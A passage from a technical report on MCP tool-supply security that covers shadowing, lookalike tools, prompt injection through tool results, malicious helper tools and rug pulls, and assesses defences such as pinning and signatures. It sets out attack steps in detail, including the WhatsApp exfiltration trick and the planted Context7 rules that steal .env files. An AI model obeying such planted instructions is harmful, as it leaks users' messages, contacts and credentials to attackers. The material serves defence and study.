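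The similarity of the tools matters as well as their number. *ToolMATH* (2026) gave models mathematical problems that required several tool calls and added tools that resembled the right ones. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew even without close lookalikes, and lookalikes made the decline worse, especially on longer problems. Giving the model a shortlist doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500, and accuracy sometimes fell. The paper explains that near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, can keep the right tool off the shortlist or confuse the model once it reads them.

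Overlapping tools can interfere with each other even if each call succeeds. Microsoft illustrates this with Magentic-One, its system of cooperating agents, which already has a web browser and a command line. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the system has three ways to work on the same project. If an agent switches to another branch (a separate line of work on the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. An agent that moves between the two may then edit the wrong version.

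These failures can happen even when every supplier is honest, and testing each tool alone wouldn't reveal them. An email tool with a `recipient_id` field may work well on its own, then lose nearly all its calls when the user adds a tool with a `to` field, even though its supplier has changed nothing. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about name collisions, which can occur even if each server's list is accurate, because the ambiguity exists only once a host merges the lists. The result may only be a slower or more expensive service, but it can be worse if the user's employer approved one email provider for confidential messages and the agent uses another.

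### Prefixes, verified publishers and review

Server prefixes solve the first case if the host also uses them when it calls the tool. According to Microsoft, Claude Code adds such prefixes, while OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error if two names clash. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI adopted a consistent format for all MCP tools in April 2026. But the model can't tell from a prefix which supplier the user wants, and an imitator can choose a plausible server name. Prefixes also don't prevent tools from promoting themselves.

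Verifying publishers is a remedy for imitation. The MCP Registry checks accounts and domains when a publisher lists a server, but Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the verified identity must stay attached to the tool until the agent calls it. Signed tool definitions might help with this. The host could then refuse a lookalike from the wrong publisher, or name both publishers when it asks the user to choose. Someone still has to specify which publisher is the right one, since an attacker can verify a domain of their own. Verification also doesn't stop a publisher from exaggerating how good its tool is.

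Registry review is the only one of these remedies aimed at self-promotion, and reviewers can also look for imitations among the tools they list. They can't check for collisions with tools that a user installs from elsewhere. They would probably catch "the best tool in the world", but they may miss subtler advertising. When Wang and colleagues asked five models to flag suspicious descriptions, the models flagged 37.5 per cent of those with that phrase, 10 per cent of the unaltered ones and at most 5 per cent of the polished advertisements. A reviewer who performed like these models would reject unaltered descriptions more often than polished advertisements.

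Reviewers can't simply forbid wording that attracts calls. Li, Qiao and Gao found that models often favour descriptions that explain a tool's inputs, and users benefit from those explanations. But reviewers can demand evidence for claims about quality. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) warns that without such evidence, a registry may become uninformative, as a market does when buyers can't tell good products from bad.

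Blankenstein and colleagues instead propose filtering the list down to tools that can do the task, then picking one at random. This greatly reduced bias in their tests, and it removes most of the reward for exaggerating in a tool's description. It is fair to honest suppliers but offers little protection against imitation, because a convincing copy passes the filter and receives an equal share of the calls. If an attacker got five copies onto a list with one trusted tool, the copies would receive about five of every six calls.

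## Tool results that change later calls

Shadowing, imitation and self-promotion depend on text a supplier writes about a tool. The text a tool returns can also steer the agent, and it often comes from someone other than the supplier. An email tool returns messages from anyone who has the user's address, and a search tool returns pages from anyone with a website. If the user asks the assistant to check the inbox before emailing Dana, the messages it reads are already in the shared context when the model fills in the recipient.

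Shi and colleagues write *D* for the set of tool descriptions and *m* for the agent's memory of the conversation. A planted description changes *D* and a tool result changes *m*, and either can change a call to another tool.

A harmful tool result may contain an instruction, such as "send all replies to this address", which makes it a prompt injection. A result can also change a later call without containing an instruction. If a contacts tool returns the wrong address for Dana, the model will probably copy it into `send_email`, and a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it.

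### A received message that redirected outgoing ones

The clearest early demonstration of the first kind is in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server with two tools, `list_chats`, which listed the user's chats, and `send_message`, which sent messages. They first attacked this set-up through a malicious server that changed its tool's description after approval. In a second experiment, added on 9 April 2025, they removed that server, and the attacker needed only the user's phone number.

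The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it when it called `list_chats`. The message reused the proxy story from the email experiment, with the attacker's phone number in place of an email address. It also asked for the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts, supposedly to verify the user's identity. Cursor's agent complied and sent the contacts to the attacker with `send_message`.

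Vetting the supplier would not have helped. The WhatsApp server accurately returned a message someone had sent, and then sent another as the agent asked. A reviewer who read the server's code and descriptions would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful text didn't exist until the attacker sent it.

The authority test from the discussion of shadowing still gives the right answer, since a stranger has no authority over where the user's messages go. But the test is harder to automate here, because the planted text came through the same server that provides `send_message`. A host that only compared the two servers would find no conflict.

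The researchers could not reuse the text from their malicious server unchanged, because `list_chats` returns structured records in which a message is only one field. They opened the message with characters that imitated the end of a record: a closing quotation mark, two empty fields about the last sender, and a closing brace. This presumably made the rest of the text appear to be outside the message. Invariant Labs compares the trick to early SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that ends a form's data field early, so that the database runs the rest as a command.

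Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing data to the database separately from the command, but they can't separate the two for a model. Even if the server labels the attacker's quotation mark as part of the message, the attack may still mislead the model.

The message also asked the model to use its reasoning to move the instructions to the end of the context, as an important memory. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen numbers to the right, where Cursor's confirmation dialog would probably hide them.

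### Whether results are harder to exploit

The researchers found the attack slightly harder to carry out through a tool's result than through a tool's description. They suggested that models may treat results as less privileged. Some developers train models on an "instruction hierarchy", which teaches them to give instructions from the developer or user more weight than text that a tool returns. The researchers also thought the model was less likely to follow results word for word because they were less prominent in the context. They didn't test either explanation. They also didn't report how many runs they compared or which model they used, so the difference itself is uncertain.

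A later experiment points the other way, although it tests the question only indirectly. *MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark of tool poisoning built on the tools of more than 45 real MCP servers. Its researchers took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. They compared these with texts written specifically for descriptions, using the small model Qwen3-8b:

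| Text planted in a description | Success with reasoning on | Success with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Written for descriptions | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Taken from InjecAgent | 0.1% | 0.0% |

*MCPTox* suggests that a tool result is more prominent than a description, because a result is normally the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model has had since the start. This contradicts Invariant Labs' guess about prominence. The *MCPTox* explanation is also unproven, because the paper doesn't report how well the InjecAgent texts worked as results on the same model. The texts may have failed as descriptions for a simpler reason, which the paper touches on. An instruction in a result can demand immediate action, but one in a description has to specify when the model should act, and the InjecAgent texts didn't.

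The two experiments suggest only that attackers have to write for the channel they use. Invariant Labs' text for a tool description failed in a tool result until the researchers adapted it, and InjecAgent's texts for tool results failed as tool descriptions. To find out which channel is more dangerous, researchers would need to test both on the same models, with attackers pursuing the same goal and putting equal effort into each.

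Newer work hasn't settled this. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models and included attacks through tool results, but its breakdown by attack type gives no separate success rate for them.

There is better evidence that tool descriptions and tool results need different defences. Shi and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection transferred poorly to descriptions that change how an agent uses other tools. This is unsurprising for defences that only inspect or label tool results, since a planted description never passes through them.

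### Instructions in a documentation service

An agent reading documentation may be reading text from as many strangers as it would in WhatsApp messages, and it may have more reason to follow that text. Documentation looks safer because the strangers' text is less obvious there.

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Upstash, the company that runs it, let library maintainers add "Custom Rules", instructions to help assistants interpret the documentation. Researchers at the security company Noma found that Context7 delivered these rules to assistants exactly as submitted, a flaw they named ContextCrush. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the server had about 50,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and more than 8 million downloads from the package store npm.

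An attacker could exploit the flaw in three steps:

1. Register a library on Context7 with a GitHub account.
2. Put malicious instructions in its Custom Rules.
3. Wait for a developer's assistant to request the library's documentation.

In the researchers' demonstration, the planted rules told an assistant to search for `.env` files, which often contain passwords and access keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files as a supposed cleanup. Context7 only had to return text, because the assistant could follow these instructions with the access it already had to the developer's machine.

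The attack would reach only developers whose assistants looked up the attacker's library. But the researchers warned that attackers could manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores to make a malicious library look credible. Developers who trusted Upstash were also relying on the maintainer of every library their assistants looked up.

The researchers disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and deployed a fix on 23 February that sanitised the rules and added other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

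Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), which the US government's vulnerability database published six months after the disclosure, shows a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. That score came from the security company VulnCheck, not the government. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* gives the detailed ratings behind the score, which record no effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of Context7 itself and a high effect on all three in the systems connected to it. These ratings accurately describe a result that changes how an agent uses other tools. They may also explain part of the disagreement over severity, since a user who looked only for damage to Context7 would find none.

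ContextCrush is also harder to fix cleanly than the WhatsApp attack. A host could reasonably tell the model to treat chat messages only as information, because nobody expects an assistant to obey a stranger's message. But Context7's rules were meant to be followed. A maintainer might use them to steer assistants away from an obsolete function, and that would stop working if the host told the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result.

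Authority is again a workable test. A maintainer can say how to use the library but has no authority over the developer's passwords or files. But a filter has to apply that test to the wording of a rule, and an attacker can describe stealing a file as a step in setting up the library.

### Helpers that harvest and pollute

In both cases the supplier was honest. A malicious supplier can also use results to change the agent's later calls, and it has more control because it decides what its tool returns each time. The hard part is getting the agent to call the tool.

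Li, Cui and colleagues (2026; first version April 2025) studied a way around this in *Les Dissonances*. In their attack, a malicious tool is described as a helper that prepares a popular tool's input or checks its output, so the agent calls the helper just before or just after the popular tool. This first step is shadowing through a description, because the description changes the sequence of calls. The next step depends on the data that passes between the tools.

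The paper distinguishes two kinds of harm:

- **Harvesting** takes information from the agent. The helper asks for data as one of its inputs, and the agent supplies it from the user's request or from an earlier tool's result.
- **Polluting** puts false information into the task. The helper returns altered data, which the agent passes to the next tool or gives to the user.

One of the researchers' helper tools was described as checking locations for another tool that finds the nearest airport. Its input field called for the place the user had named and the user's current physical address. The agent supplied the address if it knew it from the conversation. The request looked reasonable because a location checker might well compare the two locations.

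Another helper prepared searches for a YouTube tool that expects a search term and a number, separated by a comma. If the user asked about a certain presidential candidate, the helper could return that candidate's name with "scandal" added. The agent then ran that search with the genuine YouTube tool. A third helper, presented as a check on a financial data tool's figures, ran after that tool and raised the reported stock price by 10 per cent.

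The agents often called helper tools they didn't need. GPT-4o-mini could convert company names into stock symbols by itself, but the agent tended to use a tool for this when one was available. The researchers explain that agents of this type generally prefer outside information to the model's own knowledge. That is usually sensible, since that knowledge goes out of date.

Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to measure how many existing tools were vulnerable to the attack. For each target tool, Chord writes a malicious helper, gives an agent suitable tasks, and checks whether the helper gets called, receives the data and corrupts the outcome. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular libraries for building agents. They tested the 66 they could run without paid accounts or elaborate setup, using GPT-4o by default. The table adds up their results for the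 two libraries.

| Outcome | Helper runs before the target | Helper runs after the target | Either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the helper | 47 tools | 35 tools | 50 tools (75%) |
| Helper harvests data | 45 tools | 31 tools | 48 tools (72%) |
| Helper pollutes the task | 35 tools | 25 tools | 45 tools (68%) |

These percentages give the share of targets that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers counted a target as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts, with the helper running either before or after the target, and Chord could rewrite a helper's description when its first version did poorly. Of the tools that Chord could pollute, about half were polluted in at least two of five attempts. Harvesting was more reliable when the helper ran first. Among the vulnerable LangChain tools, the median success rate was 100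 per cent when the helper ran first and 30 per cent when it ran second.

"Vulnerable" here mostly describes how the agent combines tools, since the 66 tools weren't themselves faulty. A helper can offer to assist with any tool that needs a particular kind of input. The researchers also assume that a developer has already installed the malicious helper, and the study doesn't report how often that happens.

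More capable models may be easier targets for this attack. When the researchers reused their LangChain helpers with other models, GPT-4o called them before the target in 75.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.9 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Llama was partly protected because it often misunderstood the order in which it should use the tools or produced invalid calls. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and none of them is current.

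Polluted results are hard to catch because they often contain nothing that looks like an attack. The researchers repeated the experiment on ten targets with a detector that checked tool results for prompt injection. Helpers that ran first polluted 17.65 per cent of attempts without the detector and 20 per cent with it. For helpers that ran second, the rate fell from 40.74 to 28.57 per cent, but the samples were small. The altered YouTube search contains only a name, a word and a number, so a detector would have to know what the user had asked for to recognise it as wrong.

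Some pollution is accidental, as are some harmful descriptions. In one of the researchers' runs, polluted data led an agent that was looking up Netflix's share price to use Nike's stock symbol. A badly written lookup tool could cause the same mistake by accident, and the next tool would then return an accurate price for the wrong company.

### How the two channels differ

Descriptions and results end up in the same context, but they give an attacker different opportunities.

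| | Tool description | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| When it enters the context | Usually when the host loads its tools, before the first call | After a call, so it affects only later steps |
| Who can write it | The supplier, or someone who gains control of the server | The supplier, and anyone whose text the tool retrieves |
| How long it lasts | In every conversation while the tool is connected and loaded | Until the conversation ends or the host removes it, unless the agent stores or retrieves it again |
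| Whether a call is needed | No | Yes, but a call to a trusted tool is enough |
| Whether anyone can review it beforehand | Yes, though the supplier may change it later | Usually not |
| Whether an ordinary log of calls shows it | No | Yes |

The most important difference is probably who can write the text. To plant text in a tool description, an attacker has to publish a server and persuade someone to install it, or take over one that people already use. To plant text in a tool result, the attacker may only have to send a message or register a library. But the attacker can count on the model reading a tool description, while a planted message has no effect if the agent never opens it.

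The table slightly simplifies the timing. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the descriptions of a tool's individual inputs also reach the model, and matter most when the model is filling in a call. These arrive with the tool list, so a host can inspect them at the same time as the main description. All twelve agent-building frameworks they tested requested that list at most once per session. Tool results, however, arrive throughout the session, and the host would have to check each one before the model reads it.

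A scanner that runs only when tools are loaded can therefore miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checked tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length, and it rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. Several of those it missed put the harmful text outside the description, including in tool results, where even a perfect description scanner would not have found it.

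How long a planted result lasts depends on where the text is kept. Closing a conversation removes it from that conversation's context, but the WhatsApp message remains in the user's account, and the agent may read it again the next time it lists the chats. Some agents also save notes or whole conversations, which can carry the planted text into a later session where the agent hasn't called the original tool. Uninstalling the WhatsApp server would not delete those notes.

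Tool results have the advantage that an investigator can read them in the full log exactly as the agent received them. If a stranger's message redirects an email meant for Dana, the log will contain that message but attribute it to the trusted server that returned it, so the investigator has to work out who wrote each part. A host needs the same information in advance to stop the email before it is sent. Taint tracking aims to provide it by labeling data by its source and following that data through later steps.

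## Rug pulls and what an approval covers

A host can inspect a tool description before the model reads it, but the inspection covers only the text the server sent at the time. In a rug pull, a user or organisation approves a tool, and someone later makes a harmful change to what the host loads or runs under that approval. This is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program relies on an earlier check of something that may have changed since.

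The size of the gap depends on what the host records when the user approves. Suppose the user approves the `add` server on Monday and the host stores only its name. By Friday the server may send a different description, run different code or belong to someone else, and the host will still treat it as approved. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) argue in *ETDI* that standard hosts behave roughly this way. After the user approves a tool, they say, the host typically doesn't fetch and check its full definition again before each call.

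Honest suppliers also change a tool after the user has approved it, every time they publish an update. A host that notices a change therefore has to work out, or ask the user, whether the change is harmful.

### What can change after approval

*MCP-38* lists several kinds of rug pull, including swapped descriptions, redirected addresses, backdoored code and compromised dependencies (the other packages a server relies on). The table groups these by what changes and adds another kind, a change of owner.

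| What changes | Example | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The description | `add` arrives with a new passage about `send_email` | The new text, if the host displays it or reports the change |
| The code behind an unchanged description | `send_email` starts copying messages to a stranger | Perhaps a new version number; the menus and dialogs look the same |
| The configuration | The entry named `add` now starts a different program | An edit to a settings file, if they read it |
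| A remote service | The operator changes the software on its own machines, or moves the service to another address | Usually nothing, or a new address in a registry entry |
| The publisher or owner | A developer sells the package or loses control of the account | A different name on the package's page, if they look |

Remote services are the hardest to monitor. A local server's code is on the user's computer, where a security tool can compare it with an earlier copy, but a remote operator can change the whole service without altering any file on that computer.

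A new owner may change nothing at first, but inherits every approval that users gave the old one. The MCP Registry's check on publishers doesn't help much, because a buyer or thief who controls the account or domain also passes it.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers in a registry. The registry kept versions of each server's general description, package identifiers and remote addresses, but not of its tool definitions, so comparing entries can't reveal that a server has rewritten the description of `add`. The paper uses a change of remote address as the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, although a supplier may also move a service for ordinary reasons.

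### A server that waited for its second launch

Invariant Labs demonstrated a swapped description in the first of its two WhatsApp experiments. Its researchers connected Cursor to the trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own, whose only tool was `get_fact_of_the_day`. The attack went as follows:

1. At the first launch, the malicious server described its tool as "Get a random fact of the day." The tool took no inputs and returned some trivia about an early computer virus. A user who read the description, or even tried the tool, would have had no reason to refuse it.
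2. At the second launch, the server sent a different description under the same name. Cursor did not tell the user about the change.
3. The new description used the false proxy story to redirect messages sent with the WhatsApp server's `send_message` tool. It also directed the model to include the results of any earlier `list_chats` call, supposedly so that the proxy could verify the user.
4. When the agent next sent a message, it sent the chat history in its context to the attacker. The history left through WhatsApp itself, so the app's encryption was no obstacle.

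The agent never had to call `get_fact_of_the_day`. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call to `send_message`, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to contain only "Hi".

In this attack, shadowing and the rug pull each make up for a weakness in the other. Shadowing text is easiest to catch when a careful user reads the tool descriptions at installation, but the rug pull adds the text after that. A rug pull alone would give the attacker a changed tool that the agent might seldom call and that receives only its own inputs. Shadowing removes both limits because the new description can affect how the agent uses the WhatsApp tools as soon as it enters the context.

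The combination also undermines the sensible habit of reviewing tools in proportion to what they can do. A tool that takes no inputs and returns trivia would probably get the lightest review, but it influences the agent through its description, which the supplier can replace with anything.

The researchers point out that a sleeper server could limit its attack to a short period or to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace. An investigator who connected to the server a day later might receive the harmless description. Invariant Labs doesn't give a success rate for this experiment either.

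### A flaw in Cursor's approvals

The next case involves a configuration file rather than tool descriptions. A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers, so that a team can share one setup through a code repository. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied that approval only to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command or its arguments, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

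To exploit this, an attacker adds an entry that runs `echo`, a harmless command that prints text, and waits for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaces `echo` with a reverse shell, a program that connects the colleague's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands the attacker sends. In the researchers' proof of concept, the reverse shell ran every time the colleague opened the project. The attacker didn't need to mislead a model, because Cursor started the command itself.

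Researchers demonstrated this flaw, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real victims before the fix. Tenable, another security company, says attackers did not exploit it before its disclosure. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier. An attacker needed write access to a part of the repository the victim was using, or a way to edit files on the victim's machine. In a large team, the attacker could be an outsider who had taken over any member's account.

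Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests showed that Cursor now asked for approval after any change to an entry, even an added space.

The fix covers only the text of the entry. If the entry contains the command to start a package, and the package's publisher releases a harmful version, the text stays the same.

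### The postmark-mcp package

A similar but real attack happened in September 2025. Companies use a service called Postmark to send email from their software. Someone published an npm package, `postmark-mcp`, that let an assistant send email through Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, says that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address by putting that address in the BCC field. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious open-source packages, also dates the malicious behaviour from version 1.0.16.

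Koi also found that the publisher had copied code for the package from Postmark's official project of the same name. Postmark confirmed that it had no involvement and had never published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. Anyone who checked the publisher against Postmark's documentation could have avoided the package, even while it was still harmless.

This was a rug pull only for users who installed an early version and then updated, because they had approved a working tool that later became harmful. Users who started with version 1.0.16 approved a tool that was already harmful, and their machines had no record of earlier versions that could have warned them.

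The attack contained no text for the model to read. When a user asked the assistant to email Dana, the model proposed a normal call with Dana's address, and the host could show the user every argument. The server's code then added the hidden recipient. The host's log would therefore accurately show a normal call, but the mail service's logs would show the extra recipient, and Koi and Postmark both advised users to check those logs.

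Koi acknowledges that its damage figures are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, by about 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems also download packages. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September and puts total downloads before removal at a little over 1,643. At Koi's weekly rate, that is little more than a week of downloads, which doesn't fit Koi's account of a tool that teams had relied on for months. The fifteen clean versions before it could all have been released within days.

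When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending the hidden emails.

### Reports from 2026

A similar attack may have happened in August 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-13938* (2026) reports malicious code in the npm package `@kolbo/mcp`. The code ran when an assistant first used the server to contact its online service, and it let the attacker run any program on the user's machine. The report lists only version 1.57.1, which suggests that earlier versions were clean. This is equally consistent with the publisher turning malicious and with an intruder taking over the publisher's account.

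Microsoft (2026) published a warning on 30 June that describes an illustrative scenario, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside such cases. In the scenario, a finance team's agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices and uses a third-party server to validate bank details. The team's service owner has reviewed the server, but there has been no separate security review. One of the server's developers then changes the tool's description, but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description adds a step, presented as a fraud check, in which the agent must collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next validation request.

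If the organisation's setup doesn't require new approval when a tool's description changes, the new description takes effect immediately. Microsoft calls this stage "silent re-trust". An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, and the agent sends the summary along with the bank details. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoices on to the attacker.

Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no affected organisation and gives no count. The only unusual event in the scenario is the edit to the tool's description, and Microsoft recommends reviewing such edits as strictly as changes to the agent's instructions.

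### What MCP tells a host about changes

The older of MCP's two features concerning changes to a tool list is the list-changed notice. A server that declares support for these notices should send one when its tools change. Since July 2026, hosts have had to opt in. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the server sends the notice to clients that have opened a subscription and asked to be told about changes to the tool list. The client then requests the list again.

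Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision added a cache lifetime for tool lists. Every list must include a `ttlMs` field, which gives how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat the list as fresh. In the specification's example, the value is 300,000, or five minutes. Once that time has passed, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. If a list-changed notice arrives sooner, the cached list becomes stale immediately.

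Both features help a host keep its list up to date. *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced cache lifetimes, explains that many clients and servers struggled to keep open the long-lived connections that notices required. Clients also had no way to tell a list that changed daily from one that changed every second. The proposal's security section considers a malicious server that sets an excessively long lifetime so that clients keep using old data, and judges the risk minimal.

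In a rug pull, the new description is the danger, because the user approved the old one. A host that follows the caching rules will promptly load the attacker's new text. The server also sets the cache lifetime and decides whether to send a notice when its tools change. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* describes the lifetime as a hint rather than a guarantee, so the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends.

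In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) writes that the notice is documented as telling the client to fetch the list again, with no suggestion that the user should approve it again. In his tests with a reference client, a server changed a tool's definition after approval, and nothing in the protocol forced a new approval. The result was the same with three independently developed server libraries. He used the handshake that the July 2026 revision removed, but neither that revision's list of changes nor the specification's pages on tools and caching contain a requirement to renew approval or compare a definition with the approved one.

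The rule against varying a tool list between connections doesn't prevent attacks on selected users, because a malicious supplier can ignore it. The specification also lets the list depend on the caller's credentials, for example to hide tools that a caller has no permission to use. A host therefore can't treat a difference between two users' lists as proof of an attack.

### How pinning works

Hosts can close part of the gap themselves through pinning, which means recording the approved version of a tool and refusing or flagging any other. The usual record is a hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a longer text. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. For a tool, the calculation is

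*h* = *H*(name, description, input schema)

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. For the `add` tool, it would work like this:

1. When the user approves `add`, the host stores the hash of its name, the description "Add two numbers" and the schema with inputs `a` and `b`. It also keeps the text, so that it can show the differences later.
2. Each time the host loads the tool list, it computes the hash again.
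3. If the two hashes match, the host adds the definition to the shared context.
4. If they differ, the host keeps the new definition out of the context, shows the user what changed and asks for approval.

mcpseal, a free command-line program, works along these lines. It starts each server the user has configured and stores the hashes in a lock file, which a team can keep in its code repository. It then changes the host's configuration so that the host starts each server through mcpseal, which blocks execution when a description or schema differs.

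To prevent shadowing, the host has to compare the description's hash with the stored one before the model reads the description. If the host only blocked calls to changed tools, the new text in `get_fact_of_the_day` could still redirect `send_message`, because the attack never calls `get_fact_of_the_day`. The host also has to treat a newly added tool as a change. Otherwise a supplier could leave `add` unchanged and put the harmful text in the description of a second tool, for which the host has no stored hash.

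The hash should cover everything the model sees. Hashing the input schema covers the descriptions of individual inputs, but a host that also passes the title or output schema to the model should hash those too. The host should put the fields in a standard order before hashing, so that a change in order alone doesn't trigger a warning.

### What a pin misses

A user can pin the tool's definition, the exact version and contents of a package, or the text of a configuration entry. No single pin would have stopped every attack described here.

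| Change | Definition pin | Package pin | Configuration pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp sleeper's new description | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New command under an old name in Cursor | Too late, since the command has already run | Misses it | Catches it |
| Hidden copy added in `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it only if the entry specifies the version |
| New behaviour behind a remote address | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Misses it |
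| A tool that was harmful when approved | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The attacks in the first and third rows change different things. The sleeper's code could contain both descriptions from the start and switch between them at the second launch, so its package would never change. In `postmark-mcp` the code changed and, by Koi's account, nothing else did. A user who had pinned only the package would have caught `postmark-mcp` but missed the sleeper, and a user who had pinned only the definitions would have caught the sleeper but missed `postmark-mcp`.

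Remote services are the largest remaining gap. A matching hash proves that the metadata matches an earlier copy, but not which code is running (Wes, 2026, *The dangerous part of the AI tool is who gets to edit*). Pinning the version number can fail for the same reason. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test calls to the tools of 16 servers over 77 days and compared the responses with the original ones. In all ten rounds from day 22 onward, the same seven tools returned different responses, although every recorded server version was the same as at the start.

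Those seven changes weren't necessarily harmful, and the paper doesn't classify them as attacks or legitimate updates. Test calls are still one of the few ways to detect changes behind an unchanged definition, but answers can change for many reasons. On day 69, for example, something on the researchers' own machine made another tool appear to have changed. A malicious operator could also give correct answers to calls that look like tests, much as the sleeper server behaved well at its first launch.

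A pin only detects changes made after the user approved the tool. If the description of `add` already contained the passage about `send_email` at that point, the tool would pass every later comparison with the passage intact. Scanners and reviewers therefore have to catch planted text before the description is pinned.

### The cost of asking again

Each mismatch requires a decision, and tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive releases and found that 54.6 per cent of their original tools had changed by the latest version. Suppliers had modified 32.5 per cent and withdrawn 22.1 per cent. These figures don't show how often a user would be prompted, because releases come at different intervals and one release can change many tools.

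Most of these prompts would be about legitimate edits, such as a clearer sentence or an additional input. Users who see many warnings about harmless changes tend to stop reading them, and the pin does little to protect a user who approves every change. Refusing all changes can also cause problems, since an old version of a package may keep faults that its developer has since fixed.

Wes suggests asking users for approval again only when a change widens what the tool may do, for example when it adds a new action, kind of data or outside recipient, or weakens a confirmation step. Users then wouldn't have to approve spelling corrections. But the host has to apply the rule to changes in wording too. If it checked only inputs and permissions, it would miss the WhatsApp sleeper, because `get_fact_of_the_day` gained no new inputs or permissions. The new recipient appeared only in a sentence about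 another server's tool.

A supplier could also make the change in stages. *MCP-38* includes gradual drift as a type of rug pull in which no single edit looks alarming, but together the edits make the tool harmful. If the host compares each version only with the previous one, the user sees a series of small edits. Showing the total difference from the last version someone reviewed carefully would make the drift harder to hide, but would give the user more to read.

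Organisations can review changes centrally so that individual users don't have to, but they need a way to choose which servers to re-examine. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that concentrating on the servers that have changed most in the past leaves too many descriptions unchecked. The paper recommends tying approval to the content itself and regularly checking all servers. This makes sense for rug pulls in particular, because a sleeper server has no history of changes until it attacks.

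### Signed and versioned definitions

A pin shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. The supplier might have published an update, or an intruder might have taken over the server. A proposed addition to MCP, SEP-1766, would require each server to publish a hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from an independent software project. Published hashes would make honest updates easier to track, but an intruder who controls the server could publish a new hash along with the new description.

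Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which deals with this through digital signatures. A supplier signs each tool definition with a secret private key and makes the matching public key available to hosts, which can use it to verify the signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered definition.

The signed definition includes the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change to it requires a new version and a new signature. When a host receives a definition, it proceeds as follows:

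1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is new, it asks for approval of that version.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, it allows, blocks or warns about the tool, depending on its policy.
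6. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

Signing tool descriptions would stop an intruder who took over the `add` server without getting the supplier's key, but it would do much less against the supplier. In the WhatsApp experiment, the malicious server's own developer wrote both descriptions and could have signed both. The host would have accepted the second signature as genuine, and only the new approval prompt, which an unsigned pin also provides, would have protected the user. The same applies if an intruder steals the key or a new owner acquires it with the package.

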